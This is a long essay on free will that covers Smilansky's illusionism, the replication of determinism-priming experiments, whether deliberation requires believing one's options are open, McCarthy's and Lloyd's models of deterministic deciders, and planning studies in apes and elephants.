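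Smilansky answers that we can sensibly regret the lack of something impossible if other things worth wanting depend on it. Lenman tests this with the example of a mathematician who discovers that the aim of his life's work was incoherent. The mathematician can coherently wish he hadn't wasted his career, because he could have worked on a different problem. Ultimate justice is different because, on Smilansky's own view, there is no other way to get it.

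Smilansky has a second argument, which doesn't require anyone to want the impossible. Everyone starts with a claim not to be harmed, and people lose it only by freely doing wrong. Since people lack ultimate control, nobody acts freely in the relevant sense, so nobody loses the claim and punishment is always unjust to some extent.

But losing the claim may not require *ultimate* control. Lenman thinks justice is, roughly, the best set of principles people can find for living together. Reasonable people would want some punishment, to protect them from crime, and would want their own risk of punishment to depend on their choices. On this view, the prisoner's loss of the best years of his life may be tragic, but it isn't unjust.

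Smilansky thinks that compatibilists have no principled place to stop excusing people. Lenman illustrates the worry with a gentle man who becomes violent after a road accident damages his brain. He is hard to blame because he didn't choose his new character. But a murderer born with a similar brain didn't choose his character either, so it seems that we should excuse him too, and eventually everyone. However, a compatibilist who bases blame on the ability to respond to reasons does have a place to stop, because she can excuse either man only if his brain has left him without that ability.

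Lenman also doubts that people would lose much by giving up the illusion. Smilansky imagines an athlete who has trained for years to win a medal as a sign of his ultimate superiority and would find the truth tragic. Lenman thinks the athlete could instead consider himself lucky, enjoy his success and be less arrogant. People who think "there but for the grace of God go I" may also punish criminals less cruelly, which is a reason to spread the thought rather than suppress it.

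Humility helps less with the devoted mother, because the question is what her children owe her. But their gratitude seems to be a response to her love and effort, and both are real even if determinism is true. The children would have reason to feel less grateful if they learned that she had only been afraid of what the neighbours would say, but it is much less clear that learning her love had causes would give them such a reason.

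Smilansky also worries that the two perspectives will clash. From the compatibilist perspective, it matters enormously whether a court punishes the guilty or the innocent, while from the ultimate perspective it makes no difference. Lenman compares this to having a lot of money in a Swiss bank account and none in the Cayman Islands, which still adds up to a lot of money. He is right that the two perspectives together leave a large difference between punishing the guilty and punishing the innocent, but whether people who accepted both would still care about that difference is a question for psychology.

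### Living without the belief

Pereboom and the philosopher Gregg Caruso are optimistic sceptics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018), such sceptics think that morality, close relationships and meaning in life would all survive without the belief that people deserve blame. We could still call theft wrong, for example. We would have to give up the death penalty and punishment for its own sake, but we could still detain dangerous people, try to reform them and deter others.

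Pereboom would replace blame with forward-looking responsibility. People would still tell an offender that he did wrong, but they would do so to protect others, reconcile him with those he hurt and improve his character. Many sceptics, including Caruso, compare detaining dangerous criminals to quarantining people with an infectious disease, which we do without thinking they deserve it.

Smilansky has several objections. If the offender takes no notice, the sceptic can protest but can't blame him. A system based only on danger could detain people who have done nothing, and it would set no date for their release. And if nobody deserves prison, the state must compensate prisoners with very generous living conditions. Smilansky calls this "funishment" and argues that it would deter hardly anyone, so crime and the prison population would rise.

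The last objection seems weak, because we don't usually think that people in quarantine are owed luxury. A sceptic can say that the state owes prisoners decent conditions, but not conditions so good that people would want to go to prison. The danger of detaining people who have done nothing is more serious. Pereboom and others have tried to limit detention without appealing to desert, but Smilansky doubts that such limits would hold once people stopped believing that anyone deserves anything.

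### How many people have the illusion?

Smilansky also assumes that most people believe in *libertarian* free will. When the man at lunch says he could have had the spaghetti, he may mean it only in the sense that compatibilists and sceptics both accept. If so, his belief is true and nobody needs to protect it.

Smilansky reports that philosophy teachers often struggle to convince students of compatibilism, and that students who give up libertarian beliefs typically come to deny free will. This is some evidence, but students who have just heard determinism presented as a threat may not be typical. He also says that almost every known society has treated control as a basis for moral responsibility, but people can hold each other responsible without believing that choices are undetermined.

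Smilansky considers Calvinists a possible exception. They believed in predestination, which seems to rule out free will, yet they held one another to strict moral codes. Smilansky suggests that they never fully absorbed the doctrine. This may be right, but it also suggests that people can hear free will denied in church every week without becoming less strict about right and wrong.

### Do people behave worse without the belief?

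In 2008 the psychologists Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler published two experiments that seemed to support Smilansky's fears. In the first, 30 students read one of two passages by the biologist Francis Crick, either one saying that free will is an illusion or one that didn't discuss free will. They then all did 20 sums on a computer. The experimenters told them that a fault in the program would make each answer appear unless they pressed the space bar, and asked them to press it and work out the answers themselves. Students who had read the passage against free will let the answer appear about 14 times on average, compared with about 10 for the others.

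In the second experiment, 122 students were offered a dollar for each correct answer to 15 questions. Some marked their own work and paid themselves. Those who had first read statements supporting determinism took more money than those who had read neutral statements or statements supporting free will. *Priming determinist beliefs diminishes implicit (but not explicit) components of self-agency* describes the amount as statistically unlikely, which suggests that they cheated.

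Later researchers have mostly failed to find the same effect. *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* reports five largely unsuccessful attempts to repeat the 2008 results, with the same or very similar methods and between 162 and 982 participants each. The paper suggests that people's belief in free will is harder to change than earlier work had implied.

People tend to slow down after making a mistake, and a 2013 experiment found that they slow down less after reading a text against free will. *Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will?* repeated the experiment and found no such reduction. Participants' belief in free will weakened about as much as in the original study, so a failure to change their beliefs is unlikely to explain the result.

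*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Texts arguing against free will weakened people's belief in it by 0.29 standard deviations on average, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 39th percentile. But after correcting for small samples and journals' tendency to publish positive results, the researchers found little evidence of any effect on behaviour.

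This doesn't show that the belief has no influence. Suppose that weakening people's belief by one standard deviation increased their cheating by 0.3 standard deviations, which would be a substantial effect. A typical text would then increase cheating by only about 0.09 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, an experiment would need roughly 2,000 people in each of two groups, many more than any of the five cheating studies had.

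People who believe more strongly in free will tend to take better care of their health, according to *Free to be Healthy?*, but this doesn't show that the belief is the cause. *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will, That Best Predicts Helping* found that people's willingness to help others was more closely related to believing that the mind is separate from the body than to believing in free will.

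The experiments therefore no longer give much support to the claim that losing the belief makes people behave worse. They don't refute Smilansky either, because he is worried about what would happen if a whole society fully accepted that there is no free will, which is very different from reading a page of Crick. His argument now rests mainly on caution, since we don't know what would happen and the harm could be serious. But keeping the belief may also be harmful. Waller argues that it makes people comfortable with cruel punishments, and Smilansky agrees that many current punishments are cruel. The case for caution is weaker if the belief helps to keep those punishments in place.

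Smilansky's thesis is about morality and social life, and doesn't imply that people need the illusion to act. He says it may support "our very sense of self", by which he means people's sense of themselves as responsible and worthy of respect. In his view, the man at lunch really does choose the schnitzel, and has the ordinary control that compatibilists describe. Smilansky himself doesn't believe in libertarian free will, and presumably still makes choices like this one. If the man stopped believing in it too, he might take less pride in his achievements or feel less guilty about his mistakes, but he could still decide what to eat.

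## Whether an agent must believe its options are open

Some philosophers think that nobody can weigh up two options without believing that the past and the laws of nature leave both metaphysically open. They would say that Smilansky contradicts himself if he rejects libertarian free will and still decides what to have for lunch. If they are right and determinism is true, everyone who weighs up options is under an illusion of choice.

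An agent might have to meet any of these requirements, each of which adds to the one before:

1. It represents more than one option, as a diner does when she compares the pork and the veal.
2. It doesn't know which option it will take.
3. It believes that more than one option is metaphysically open.
4. It believes this falsely.

In a variant of the last requirement, an agent need only be *capable* of believing this falsely. That is easier to meet than it looks, because people are capable of beliefs they don't hold.

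| Requirement | Chess program | Diner who believes in determinism | Libertarian diner whose options really are open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represents several options | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it |
| Doesn't know which it will take | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it |
| Believes several are metaphysically open | Fails | Disputed | Meets it |
| Believes this falsely | Fails | Disputed | Fails |
| Is capable of believing this falsely | Fails | Meets it | Meets it |

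Even the first two requirements seem too strong for agency in general. Adams and Dickinson's rats could press a lever to get food without comparing options. A regular customer who always orders the pork, and knows that she will again today, still orders it intentionally. The requirements are more plausible for deliberation, or working out what to do. Whether deliberation requires a belief in open options is therefore a separate question from whether an agent has to deliberate.

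### Acting under the idea of freedom

In 1785 Immanuel Kant claimed that a rational being with a will can act only "under the idea of freedom". He meant, roughly, that someone reasoning about what to do has to regard her conclusion as the result of her own reasoning, not of some outside influence. As Strawson (2026) notes in *Freedom and Commitment*, Kant also made the much bolder claim that such a being is "just because of that really free in a practical respect".

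Kant also called freedom a "mere idea", which nobody can show to be real by appealing to the laws of nature. Galen Strawson doubts that the words "in a practical respect" can limit Kant's conclusion, since freedom is mainly about how we act, and if we are really free when we act, we are really free. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid was more cautious. Information Philosopher quotes his view that our natural conviction that we act freely puts the burden of proof on those who deny that we do.

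The bolder step is doubtful, since people can be wrong about their own freedom. Strawson mentions a man under a post-hypnotic command who believes he can choose either of two things, when in fact he is bound to choose a particular one. Kant could reply that this man isn't exercising his reason normally. But even if every normal reasoner has to believe something, it doesn't follow that the belief is true.

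Kant's first claim, the one that matters for agency, applies only to rational beings, not to spiders or bacteria. Kant also tied the idea of freedom to awareness of the moral law, which Strawson thinks is a mistake. A creature with no moral ideas might often have to choose between two things it badly wants, and this could be enough to make it think of itself as free.

### The locked door

Richard Taylor, who had criticised the feedback account of purpose, argued in 1966 that people can't deliberate about an act unless they believe they can do it. In *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, Cohen discusses Taylor's example of a soldier who has to obey a daily order about carrying arms. The soldier knows today's order is already on the board, but he doesn't know what it is. He can wonder whether he will be carrying a rifle today, but he doesn't seem able to deliberate whether to carry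 one. Also in 1966, Carl Ginet argued that determinism conflicts with the openness that deliberators believe their options have.

Van Inwagen gave the best-known example. A man is in a room with two doors. He believes one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but he has no idea which. Van Inwagen asks us to try to imagine this man deliberating about which door to leave by. Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, quotes Dana Nelkin's comment that the man could deliberate about which handle to jiggle, but not about which door to *open*.

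One explanation is that he doesn't believe he can open each of the doors. A diner who believes in determinism thinks the past and the laws of nature have ruled out every dish but one, and she doesn't know which one is left. If the explanation is right, it seems that she can't deliberate about the menu, just as the man can't deliberate about the doors.

People who believe in determinism still read menus and decide what to order. Van Inwagen holds that anyone who deliberates about two acts shows that he believes both are possible for him. If he is right, a determinist choosing from a menu has contradictory beliefs. Cohen compares this inconsistency to that of someone who deliberates about whether to fly to Mars while knowing he can't.

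This argument doesn't show that determinism is false. But if it works, nobody can deliberate consistently while believing in determinism.

### Not knowing, and making a difference

Pereboom accepts that the man can't deliberate about which door to open, but explains this differently. He thinks rational deliberation has two requirements, and that someone who believes in determinism can meet both.

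The first is epistemic openness. For each act she is considering, the person must be certain neither that she will do it nor that she won't. Her doing it must also be consistent with everything that is settled for her at the time, or she must at least not believe that it is inconsistent. Something is settled for her if she believes it and disregards any doubts about it, for example so that she can get on with deciding.

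The clause about not believing in an inconsistency covers people who haven't noticed one. Suppose it is settled for the diner that she will spend no more than £20. The veal costs £18, but she hasn't worked out that a 12.5% service charge brings it to £20.25. Ordering the veal is inconsistent with her budget, but she can still deliberate about it until she does the sum.

The diner can believe in determinism and still meet this condition. She believes that something about the past rules out one of the dishes, but she doesn't know what it is or which dish it rules out, so neither order conflicts with anything settled for her.

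However, the man in the room meets this condition too, since for all he knows he will leave by the left door. Pereboom therefore adds a condition about the efficacy of deliberation. To deliberate rationally between two acts, a person must believe of each that if her deliberation led her to judge it best, then under normal conditions she would do it on the basis of that deliberation.

The man fails this condition because he believes that one of the doors will stay shut even if he judges it the best one to leave by. The diner meets it because she believes that she would order whichever dish she judged best, the veal or the pork. She can believe this while also believing that the past has already fixed which judgement she will reach.

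Pereboom's condition differs in two ways from the conditional analysis of ability, which may sound similar. It concerns what a deliberator must believe, not what she is able to do, and it starts from a judgement about what is best, not from a choice. The conditional analysis had trouble with the man whose horror of blood prevented him from taking a red sweet. He doesn't meet Pereboom's condition if he knows he would refuse the sweet even after judging it best to take one.

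The words "under normal conditions" are there because people don't always do what they think best. A millionaire can deliberate about how much to give to charity even if she suspects that she will give less than she should. Cohen discusses an alternative wording, suggested by Pereboom, that requires her to believe only that she *might* act on her judgement under the actual conditions. But if "might" just means "for all she knows", the man in the room also meets the condition, because for all he knows each door could be the unlocked one.

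Nelkin's version avoids this problem. She thinks rational deliberators must see their deliberation as explaining why they do one thing rather than another. The diner's thinking about the menu can explain why she orders a starter and not a salad, but the lock explains why the man gets out by the left door and not the right.

Nelkin also argues that our sense of freedom comes from being rational deliberators, not from being human. Visual illusions depend on how human eyes and brains work, so another species might not have them. But any creature that weighs reasons to decide would have the sense of freedom, which makes it harder to dismiss as a quirk of our biology. What deliberators must believe, on her account, may also be true, because the diner's thinking can explain her order even if determinism is true.

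Pereboom and Nelkin seem to have the better explanation of the two doors. On their account, the man's situation is odd because his thinking has no influence over which door opens, whereas the diner's thinking does influence what she eats.

### A determinist gets dressed

Caruso also has a very short argument that people can deliberate while believing in determinism, which is that he does it himself. One morning he decided what to wear. He considered the weather, what he would be doing and whom he might see. He believed at the time that factors beyond his control determined what he would do. He is more certain of these two facts, he says, than of any philosophical argument against them. (He models this on G. E. Moore's "proof" of the external world.)

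An opponent could say that Caruso doesn't really believe in determinism and only thinks he does. Caruso replies that if you believe that you believe something, that seems to be enough for believing it. But someone can sincerely say that she trusts her husband and still check his phone every night. People may also have conflicting views on this subject in particular. In *Freedom and Experience*, Magill (1997) reports Galen Strawson's view that we are all natural compatibilists and natural incompatibilists at once. We accept that heredity and environment shape us, but our experience of choosing inclines us to think otherwise.

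Caruso's better reply is that his opponents can't assume he is wrong about his own beliefs, since that is what they are trying to show. His behaviour doesn't show it either, because a man who believed only that his thinking would affect which shirt he put on would behave the same way at the wardrobe as a man who believed that several shirts were metaphysically open to him.

Opponents more often say that Caruso deliberated, but not rationally, because his beliefs were inconsistent. His example can't rebut this by itself, so he relies on Pereboom's two conditions to show that his beliefs were consistent. But the example may be enough for the question about agency, because Caruso still weighed up his shirts and put one on, even if his beliefs were inconsistent.

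### Betty's buttons

Cohen thinks Pereboom's conditions are too weak and offers a counterexample. Betty can press one of two buttons. The left gives her $1,000, and the right gives $1,000 to the charity Oxfam. She is in debt, but she knows that the people Oxfam helps are much worse off.

Betty also believes that a team of neuroscientists has tossed a coin to decide which button she will press. While she deliberates, they will make her slightly more or less selfish, which will guarantee that she presses the button they picked. She doesn't know which button that is. According to Cohen, Betty meets both of Pereboom's conditions but can't rationally deliberate about which button to press.

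Cohen supports this by comparing Betty to Alex, who is watching billiards on television. The next player will hit the cue ball either to the left, which will pocket one ball, or to the right, which will pocket another. Alex can't affect the shot, so he can't deliberate about which ball to let in. Cohen thinks Betty is in the same position, because she can't affect what the neuroscientists do, and their actions guarantee which button she presses.

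Cohen then moves in steps from this case to ordinary determinism, as Pereboom does with Professor Plum, except that Cohen's cases vary what Betty *believes* will determine her choice. In the last case, she believes that the past and the laws of nature will determine it. Cohen finds no relevant difference between the cases and concludes that believing in determinism rules out rational deliberation.

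Caruso replies that Betty can deliberate in all of the cases. The causes of Betty's button-press pass through her own decision, whereas those of the billiard shot never pass through Alex. Cohen considers an exception for a person's own decisions but finds it ad hoc. The exception doesn't seem ad hoc, since deliberation is supposed to lead to a decision.

Caruso accepts Pereboom's argument about Plum, so he has to explain why the matching argument about Betty fails. He answers that deserving blame requires more control than deliberating does. To deserve blame, Plum must be the source of his act in a way that determinism rules out, but to deliberate, Betty need only believe that her act will result from her decision. Cohen thinks that the same kind of control matters in both cases, and that either both arguments succeed or both fail.

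Caruso may be conceding too much when he says that the neuroscientists make no difference. In Cohen's first case, if they make Betty more selfish, she will press the left button even if she judges that she has most reason to press the right one. Her judgement has no effect on what she does, which makes her rather like the man with the two doors. Cohen says that she still meets the efficacy condition, because it concerns normal conditions and hers aren't normal, but this looks like a fault in the condition's wording. Nelkin, who agrees with Caruso about determinism, thinks that a person who expects this kind of manipulation can't rationally deliberate.

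Ordinary determinism doesn't imply that judgements have no effect. The diner who believes in it can still think that she would order the veal if she judged it best. Cohen warns against saying that the neuroscientists matter because they are people with intentions, since it would be strange if Betty could deliberate again on learning that they weren't conscious. That is a fair point, but the diner and Betty differ in what their judgements can affect, whoever or whatever is behind the difference.

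Even if Cohen is right, his conclusion is about rationality, not agency. He says that if we discovered determinism is true, we would still weigh our reasons and do things we justifiably believe will make the world better. People who do that are agents, even if something is wrong with their beliefs.

### Believing that you are free

A different argument is that being free consists partly in believing that you are. Some conditions seem to depend on what a person believes about herself. Arguably, you make a promise only if you believe you are making one. Strawson also imagines a prize draw in which you win if you have a ticket with a prime number and believe you have won.

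He applies this idea to freedom with two imaginary people. Lucia has twenty minutes to decide whether to press a button. The consequences are momentous and finely balanced, and nothing constrains her. She may even believe in determinism and expect to say afterwards that the past determined what she did. It still seems clear to her that the choice is hers and that she can't escape it.

Luke is in the same situation, but he has no conception of himself as free or truly responsible, and no idea of what a free agent is. Strawson thinks Luke can't be free, at least in the strong sense that involves true responsibility. If so, a person must believe they are free in order to be free. Strawson finds this paradoxical, because we normally expect a true belief to be about something that exists independently of the belief.

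Luke may lack freedom, but he still seems to be an agent. If he decides that pressing the button would do slightly more good, and presses it, he has acted for a reason. In his outline of the argument, Strawson treats being a purposive agent and believing that you are free as separate requirements for freedom, which suggests that someone could be a purposive agent without believing that they are free.

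Lucia's case is also weaker evidence than it seems that determinists secretly believe their options are open. A choice might *feel* open to someone who doesn't believe that it is, just as two lines of the same length can look unequal even after you have measured them. In *Galen Strawson on Free Will*, Strawson imagines that you have ten pounds left and can either buy the last cake in the shop or put the money in an Oxfam tin. He thinks you would feel radically free even if you accepted that such freedom is impossible.

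Strawson suggests that this feeling may be a human peculiarity rather than something every self-conscious chooser must have, and that perhaps not all humans share it. *Freedom and Belief*, Campbell's review of Strawson's 1986 book of the same name, describes an exercise in which you spend a minute or two thinking of each of your smallest movements as determined, and not ultimately by you. Strawson suggests that Buddhist monks may have changed their experience of themselves much more deeply. This is speculation, but if such monks exist, they presumably still do purposeful things such as cooking, sweeping the floor and teaching their pupils.

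The same book has a chapter on "natural Epictetans", named after the Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who advised people to want things to happen as they do happen. Someone who was like this from birth might never feel torn between two options. Strawson thinks difficult choices are the main source of our belief in freedom, so a person like this might never acquire that belief, though she could still act on her desires, for example by making breakfast when she wanted it.

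Fischer and Ravizza's account of moral responsibility includes a condition on how a person sees himself. They hold that a person makes the process behind an act his own by "taking responsibility" for it. According to Cohen, this includes seeing himself, on the basis of his evidence, as an agent whose choices have effects. Fischer and Ravizza also require him to accept that he is a fair target for reactions such as resentment and gratitude.

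A determinist can easily see that his choices have effects. Requiring him to see himself as a fair target for resentment is more questionable, because he could then escape blame by changing his opinion of himself. Smilansky's manager, for example, parks in spaces meant for disabled drivers. Under this requirement, he would no longer be responsible for parking there if he became sincerely convinced that nobody could fairly resent him, which is hard to believe. In any case, the requirement is a condition on responsibility, and the manager is clearly doing something when he parks his car.

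### Must the belief be false?

Suppose libertarians are right about free will, and both dishes are open to a diner until she decides. She correctly believes that they are open, so she is under no illusion of choice, yet she reads the menu, prefers the pork and orders it. If agents had to be under this illusion, she wouldn't be an agent, and she could become one only if the past and the laws of nature closed off one of her options. It is hard to see why being right about her options should prevent her from acting.

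Even if determinism is true, it isn't obvious that most people falsely believe their options are open. Pereboom thinks that when deliberators believe they "could" do something, they often have no definite metaphysical or epistemic sense of the word in mind. A diner who thinks "I could have the veal" has probably never asked herself whether the state of the world a million years ago allows it. Magill, who assumes determinism is true, argues that our experiences of acting and deciding are consistent with it and so needn't be illusory.

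Requiring only a *capacity* for the illusion avoids the problem with the libertarian diner, because she could have been wrong. It also seems to cover people who never have the illusion. For example, a woman raised to believe in determinism might never have doubted it, and so never have believed that more than one option was metaphysically open to her. But she understands the idea, and a persuasive libertarian might one day convince her.

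But the capacity doesn't seem to contribute anything to her agency. Suppose a small brain injury leaves her unable ever to accept the libertarian's arguments but doesn't otherwise change her thinking. The next time she goes to a restaurant, she compares the dishes and orders the pork for the same reasons as before. She has lost the capacity for the illusion, but she is as much an agent as she was. Van Inwagen would say that the injury must also have destroyed her ability to deliberate. But his main evidence was the case of the man with the two doors, which Pereboom can explain without supposing that deliberators believe their options are open.

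Habits raise a different problem. A man locking his front door on the way to work usually doesn't consider leaving it unlocked, or have any belief about whether he could. He still locks it on purpose, and if a neighbour asks why, he can say that there have been burglaries. If acting requires him to exercise a capacity for the illusion of choice, then locking the door isn't an act. If he only needs to have the capacity, then he also has it while he is sneezing, so it doesn't help to explain why locking the door is something he does and sneezing is something that happens to him.

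An agent is something that acts, so we would expect what makes it an agent to be connected in some way to its acts. This is a reason to doubt the reply, which someone could make, that the requirement is about which beings are agents, not which of their movements are acts.

The requirement also excludes a being that can't be wrong about which options are open. Suppose such a being knows it can go left or right, but doesn't yet know which it will do. It considers the reasons on each side and goes left. It can't have an illusion of choice, yet it seems to have chosen.

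Anything that represents its options can presumably make a more ordinary kind of mistake about them. A rat may run towards an arm of a maze that the experimenter has just blocked, and a diner may deliberate about veal that the kitchen ran out of an hour ago. These mistakes are about local facts, such as whether the arm is blocked, and a rat can make one without having any belief about what the past and the laws of nature allow.

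## How a determined decision-maker comes to see its options as open

People often have the impression that several options are open to them, and if determinism is true, that impression has causes like everything else. Computer scientists and philosophers have proposed several ways a chooser could form this impression even though every step of its thinking is determined. The proposals differ in what the chooser ends up believing, and some of those beliefs would be true in a deterministic world.

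### Greedy John

In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, the computer scientist McCarthy (2005) divides a decision into two stages. The chooser first works out which actions are available and what each would lead to. It then compares the results and takes the action whose result it prefers. Both stages can be deterministic. But the first stage uses a branching model, which gives the result of each action without specifying which action will happen.

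With slightly simplified notation, his two formulas are:

Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s)), s)

Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s)) then a1 else a2

Here s is a situation, a1 and a2 are actions, and Result(a1, s) is the situation that would follow from doing a1 in s. The top formula means that the actor does whatever action Choose returns. The bottom one means that Choose returns a1 if the actor prefers its result, and a2 otherwise.

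McCarthy's example is greedy John, who always prefers to have more money. Action A1 would leave him with $2 million and action A2 with $1 million. Choose compares the two results and picks A1 because John prefers the $2 million. The top formula then implies that John does A1. Given his greed, nothing else could happen, but he had to represent taking the smaller sum to make the choice.

Nothing in John's model is false. Choosing A2 would leave him with $1 million, even though he was never going to choose it. The model leaves out what determines his choice, but it doesn't imply that his choice is undetermined.

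In an earlier paper, McCarthy (2000) defined what one part of a deterministic system *can* do, as opposed to what it will do. We imagine cutting the wires that carry the part's signals to the rest of the system and sending our own signals instead. The part can bring about any result that some sequence of these signals would produce.

In his example, a counter starts at 0. At each step it adds the signal from part A and twice the signal from part C. A's rule makes it send 2 at the start, while C sends 0, so the counter goes straight to 2. The counter never goes down, so it is never at 1. If A had sent 1 instead, the counter would have gone to 1, so A can put the counter at 1 but won't. C can't, because A's signal takes the counter past 1 whatever C sends.

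McCarthy argues that a program that decides by reasoning should apply this sense of "can" to itself. It hasn't yet computed what it will do, so it is right to consider everything its outputs could achieve. A diner who thinks "I can have the veal" in this sense believes only that the veal would come if she decided to order it. Her belief is true even if she is bound to choose the pork.

As a theory of ability, this has the same weakness as the conditional analysis. What a person can do depends on where we make the cut. If we cut at the movements of her joints, she can jump over a building. If we cut at the nerve signals to her muscles, she can't, but she can ride a unicycle without ever having learned. McCarthy also imagines cutting at an "organ of will", which passes decisions to the rest of the brain. Even then, the man with a horror of blood can take a red sweet, because his hand would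 move if the organ sent that decision.

McCarthy thinks there is no single best place to cut. This doesn't weaken his explanation of why options look open, which only requires that the belief that they are open be useful for choosing and true in the sense the chooser means.

### The same moves from a table

One program for noughts and crosses might examine each legal move and the replies to it. Another might look up the right move for every position in a stored table. The two could play identical games, but only the first has free will in McCarthy's sense, because the second never considers a move it doesn't make. A measure based on behaviour alone, like that of MacDermott and colleagues, would give both programs the same score.

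Practice often has a similar effect on people. A learner driver may weigh up whether to brake, while an experienced driver just brakes. McCarthy thinks that much of what people do, and almost everything animals do, is a direct reaction of this kind.

Calling the comparison of moves "free will" is generous. McCarthy accepts that some readers will want to call it imitation free will, and he leaves praise and blame aside. His explanation of the *feeling* of freedom is more useful here. He says that people can introspect on the stage at which they have identified their options. Someone who describes her own thinking at that stage will accurately report that she has several options. Chess programs also have options at this stage, but they are not conscious of having them.

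### What apes and children can represent

McCarthy proposed an experiment to find out whether apes compare the consequences of their actions. An ape moves a lever to the left or right, which pushes a prize off that side of a shelf. The prize bounces off six baffles and ends up with either the ape or a rival. Each baffle has two settings, so there are 2⁶ = 64 arrangements. An ape that practises on 32 of them could memorise the answers. If it also does well on the other 32, it is probably following the prize's path in its head. But it might follow only one path and move the lever the other way whenever that path led to the rival.

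*Younger apes and human children plan their moves in a maze task* (Völter and Call, 2014) describes a similar experiment without any training. Twelve great apes and 24 children had to move a reward down through gaps in an upright maze, avoiding traps that changed from trial to trial. Younger apes and five-year-olds planned up to two steps ahead, while four-year-olds planned only one.

Tecwyn, Thorpe and Chappell (2013) got a less favourable result in *A novel test of planning ability*. Orangutans and bonobos had to turn paddles to roll food towards an opening. Most succeeded when they could start with the paddle holding the food, but they did badly when they had to turn other paddles first, perhaps because they couldn't resist going for the food. McCarthy was probably too pessimistic about apes, but they don't look ahead reliably.

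Other experiments test whether animals and children can prepare for two outcomes at once. In 2016 the psychologists Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf dropped a reward into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. To be sure of catching it, a subject had to cover both exits. Four-year-olds did this immediately and consistently, but two-year-olds and great apes tended to cover only one.

Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024), in *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, report that across their studies five of 14 apes and monkeys covered both exits of a tube at some point without having seen it done, but all five went back to covering one. Hope, Dittakul and colleagues (2025), in *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*, tried a similar tube with 12 elephants. One elephant, Nammei, covered both exits with her trunk in 89 of 299 trials on her own. None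 of the others did so in more than eight trials.

An animal that fails this test may still be able to represent two outcomes. Seed and Dickerson note in *Future thinking* that apes and young children may not understand tubes well, since they expect food dropped into a slanted tube to fall straight down. Turan-Küçük and Kibbe (2024) point out that a subject has to represent the actions it could take as well as the outcomes.

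Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2021), in *Chimpanzees consider alternative possibilities*, therefore used an action that comes more naturally to chimpanzees. They hid a piece of apple in one of two containers, each on its own platform, and threaded a single rope through both platforms. A chimpanzee that pulled both ends of the rope got both containers, but one that pulled a single end lost the other container. The chimpanzees pulled both ends more often when they hadn't seen where the apple went. They were also less likely to open the other container after finding the apple, so they probably didn't expect two pieces.

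*Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes* (Engelmann, Völter and colleagues, 2023) describes a later experiment in which a person tried to steal food from chimpanzees by dropping a stone down a tube to tip over one of two platforms. The chimpanzees held both platforms steady in 73% of trials when the tube was forked and the stone could hit either, compared with 49% when the tube was straight and it could hit only one.

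Redshaw and Suddendorf reply that the chimpanzees often held both platforms when they had no reason to, and that an exit above each piece of food may simply have drawn their attention to both. Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *Invited Reply*, accept that this is possible but say it can't explain the rope experiment.

*Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (Jones and Call, 2024) provides further evidence. A chimpanzee chose one of two cups, one of which hid a grape, and could then swap its choice for half a grape. On average, the chimpanzees swapped about 53% of the time if they hadn't seen the grape go in, and about 11% if they had. This difference is hard to explain unless they registered that their guess might be wrong.

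In the experiments with hidden food, the food was already in place, so only one of the two possibilities was real. The chimpanzees were still right to allow for both, given what they knew. Allowing for both does not require a belief that the future is undetermined.

These tests also concern what the world might do, which the 2024 reply distinguishes from thinking about what one can do oneself. The latter may be more basic. Even three-year-olds seem to reason about possibilities when choosing between a container that might hold what they want and one that certainly does. Children may therefore see their own actions as options early on, long before they have a theory about free will.

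### A decider that does the opposite

In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Lloyd (2012) attributes the impression of freedom to a limit on prediction. He uses "decider" for anything that takes in information and makes a decision. His argument adapts Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever finish.

Suppose that every decider and every question has a number, and that all the questions are yes-or-no. Each decider has to answer within a time limit, and silence counts as "no". The answers then form a grid:

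| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **Yes** | No | No |
| Decider 2 | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Decider 3 | No | No | **Yes** |
| Contrarian | No | Yes | No |

Suppose we had a general method that could always predict, within the time limit, what any decider will answer to any question. We could use it to build a contrarian. On question 1 the contrarian predicts decider 1's answer and gives the opposite, on question 2 it does the same with decider 2, and so on.

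Because the method is fast enough, the contrarian also answers in time. (A careful proof has to allow for the little extra time it takes to reverse the answer.) The contrarian is therefore one of the deciders and has its own number, perhaps 700. On question 700 it predicts its own answer and gives the opposite. Whatever the method predicts is then wrong, so no such method can exist.

The contrarian is fully determined, and a slower method can predict it. Lloyd notes that time proportional to the square of the limit is enough, so for a limit of 1,000 steps, the slower method might need about a million.

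Lloyd sometimes claims more than he proves. He says that predicting our decisions takes, on average, at least as much computation as making them. The theorem shows only that a *general* method must *sometimes* take longer than the decider, which doesn't rule out quickly predicting a particular decision, such as what one person will have for lunch.

Lloyd gives the example of a restaurant in Santa Fe that he went to for years. Each time he studied the menu for a long time, felt that anything was possible, and ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order. She could predict it because she knew him, without a method that works for every possible decider.

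He also says that a decider can't know her decision beforehand without effectively simulating the whole process of reaching it. But a regular customer who always orders the pork can know what she'll choose before she opens the menu.

### Lloyd's four questions

Lloyd's test consists of four questions that a decider asks itself:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I decide by a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
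3. Can I model and simulate, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

A decider that answers yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth is likely to *believe* that it has free will. Lloyd says that anyone who answers yes to all four is lying, but the theorem supports this only if question 4 is about all of one's decisions.

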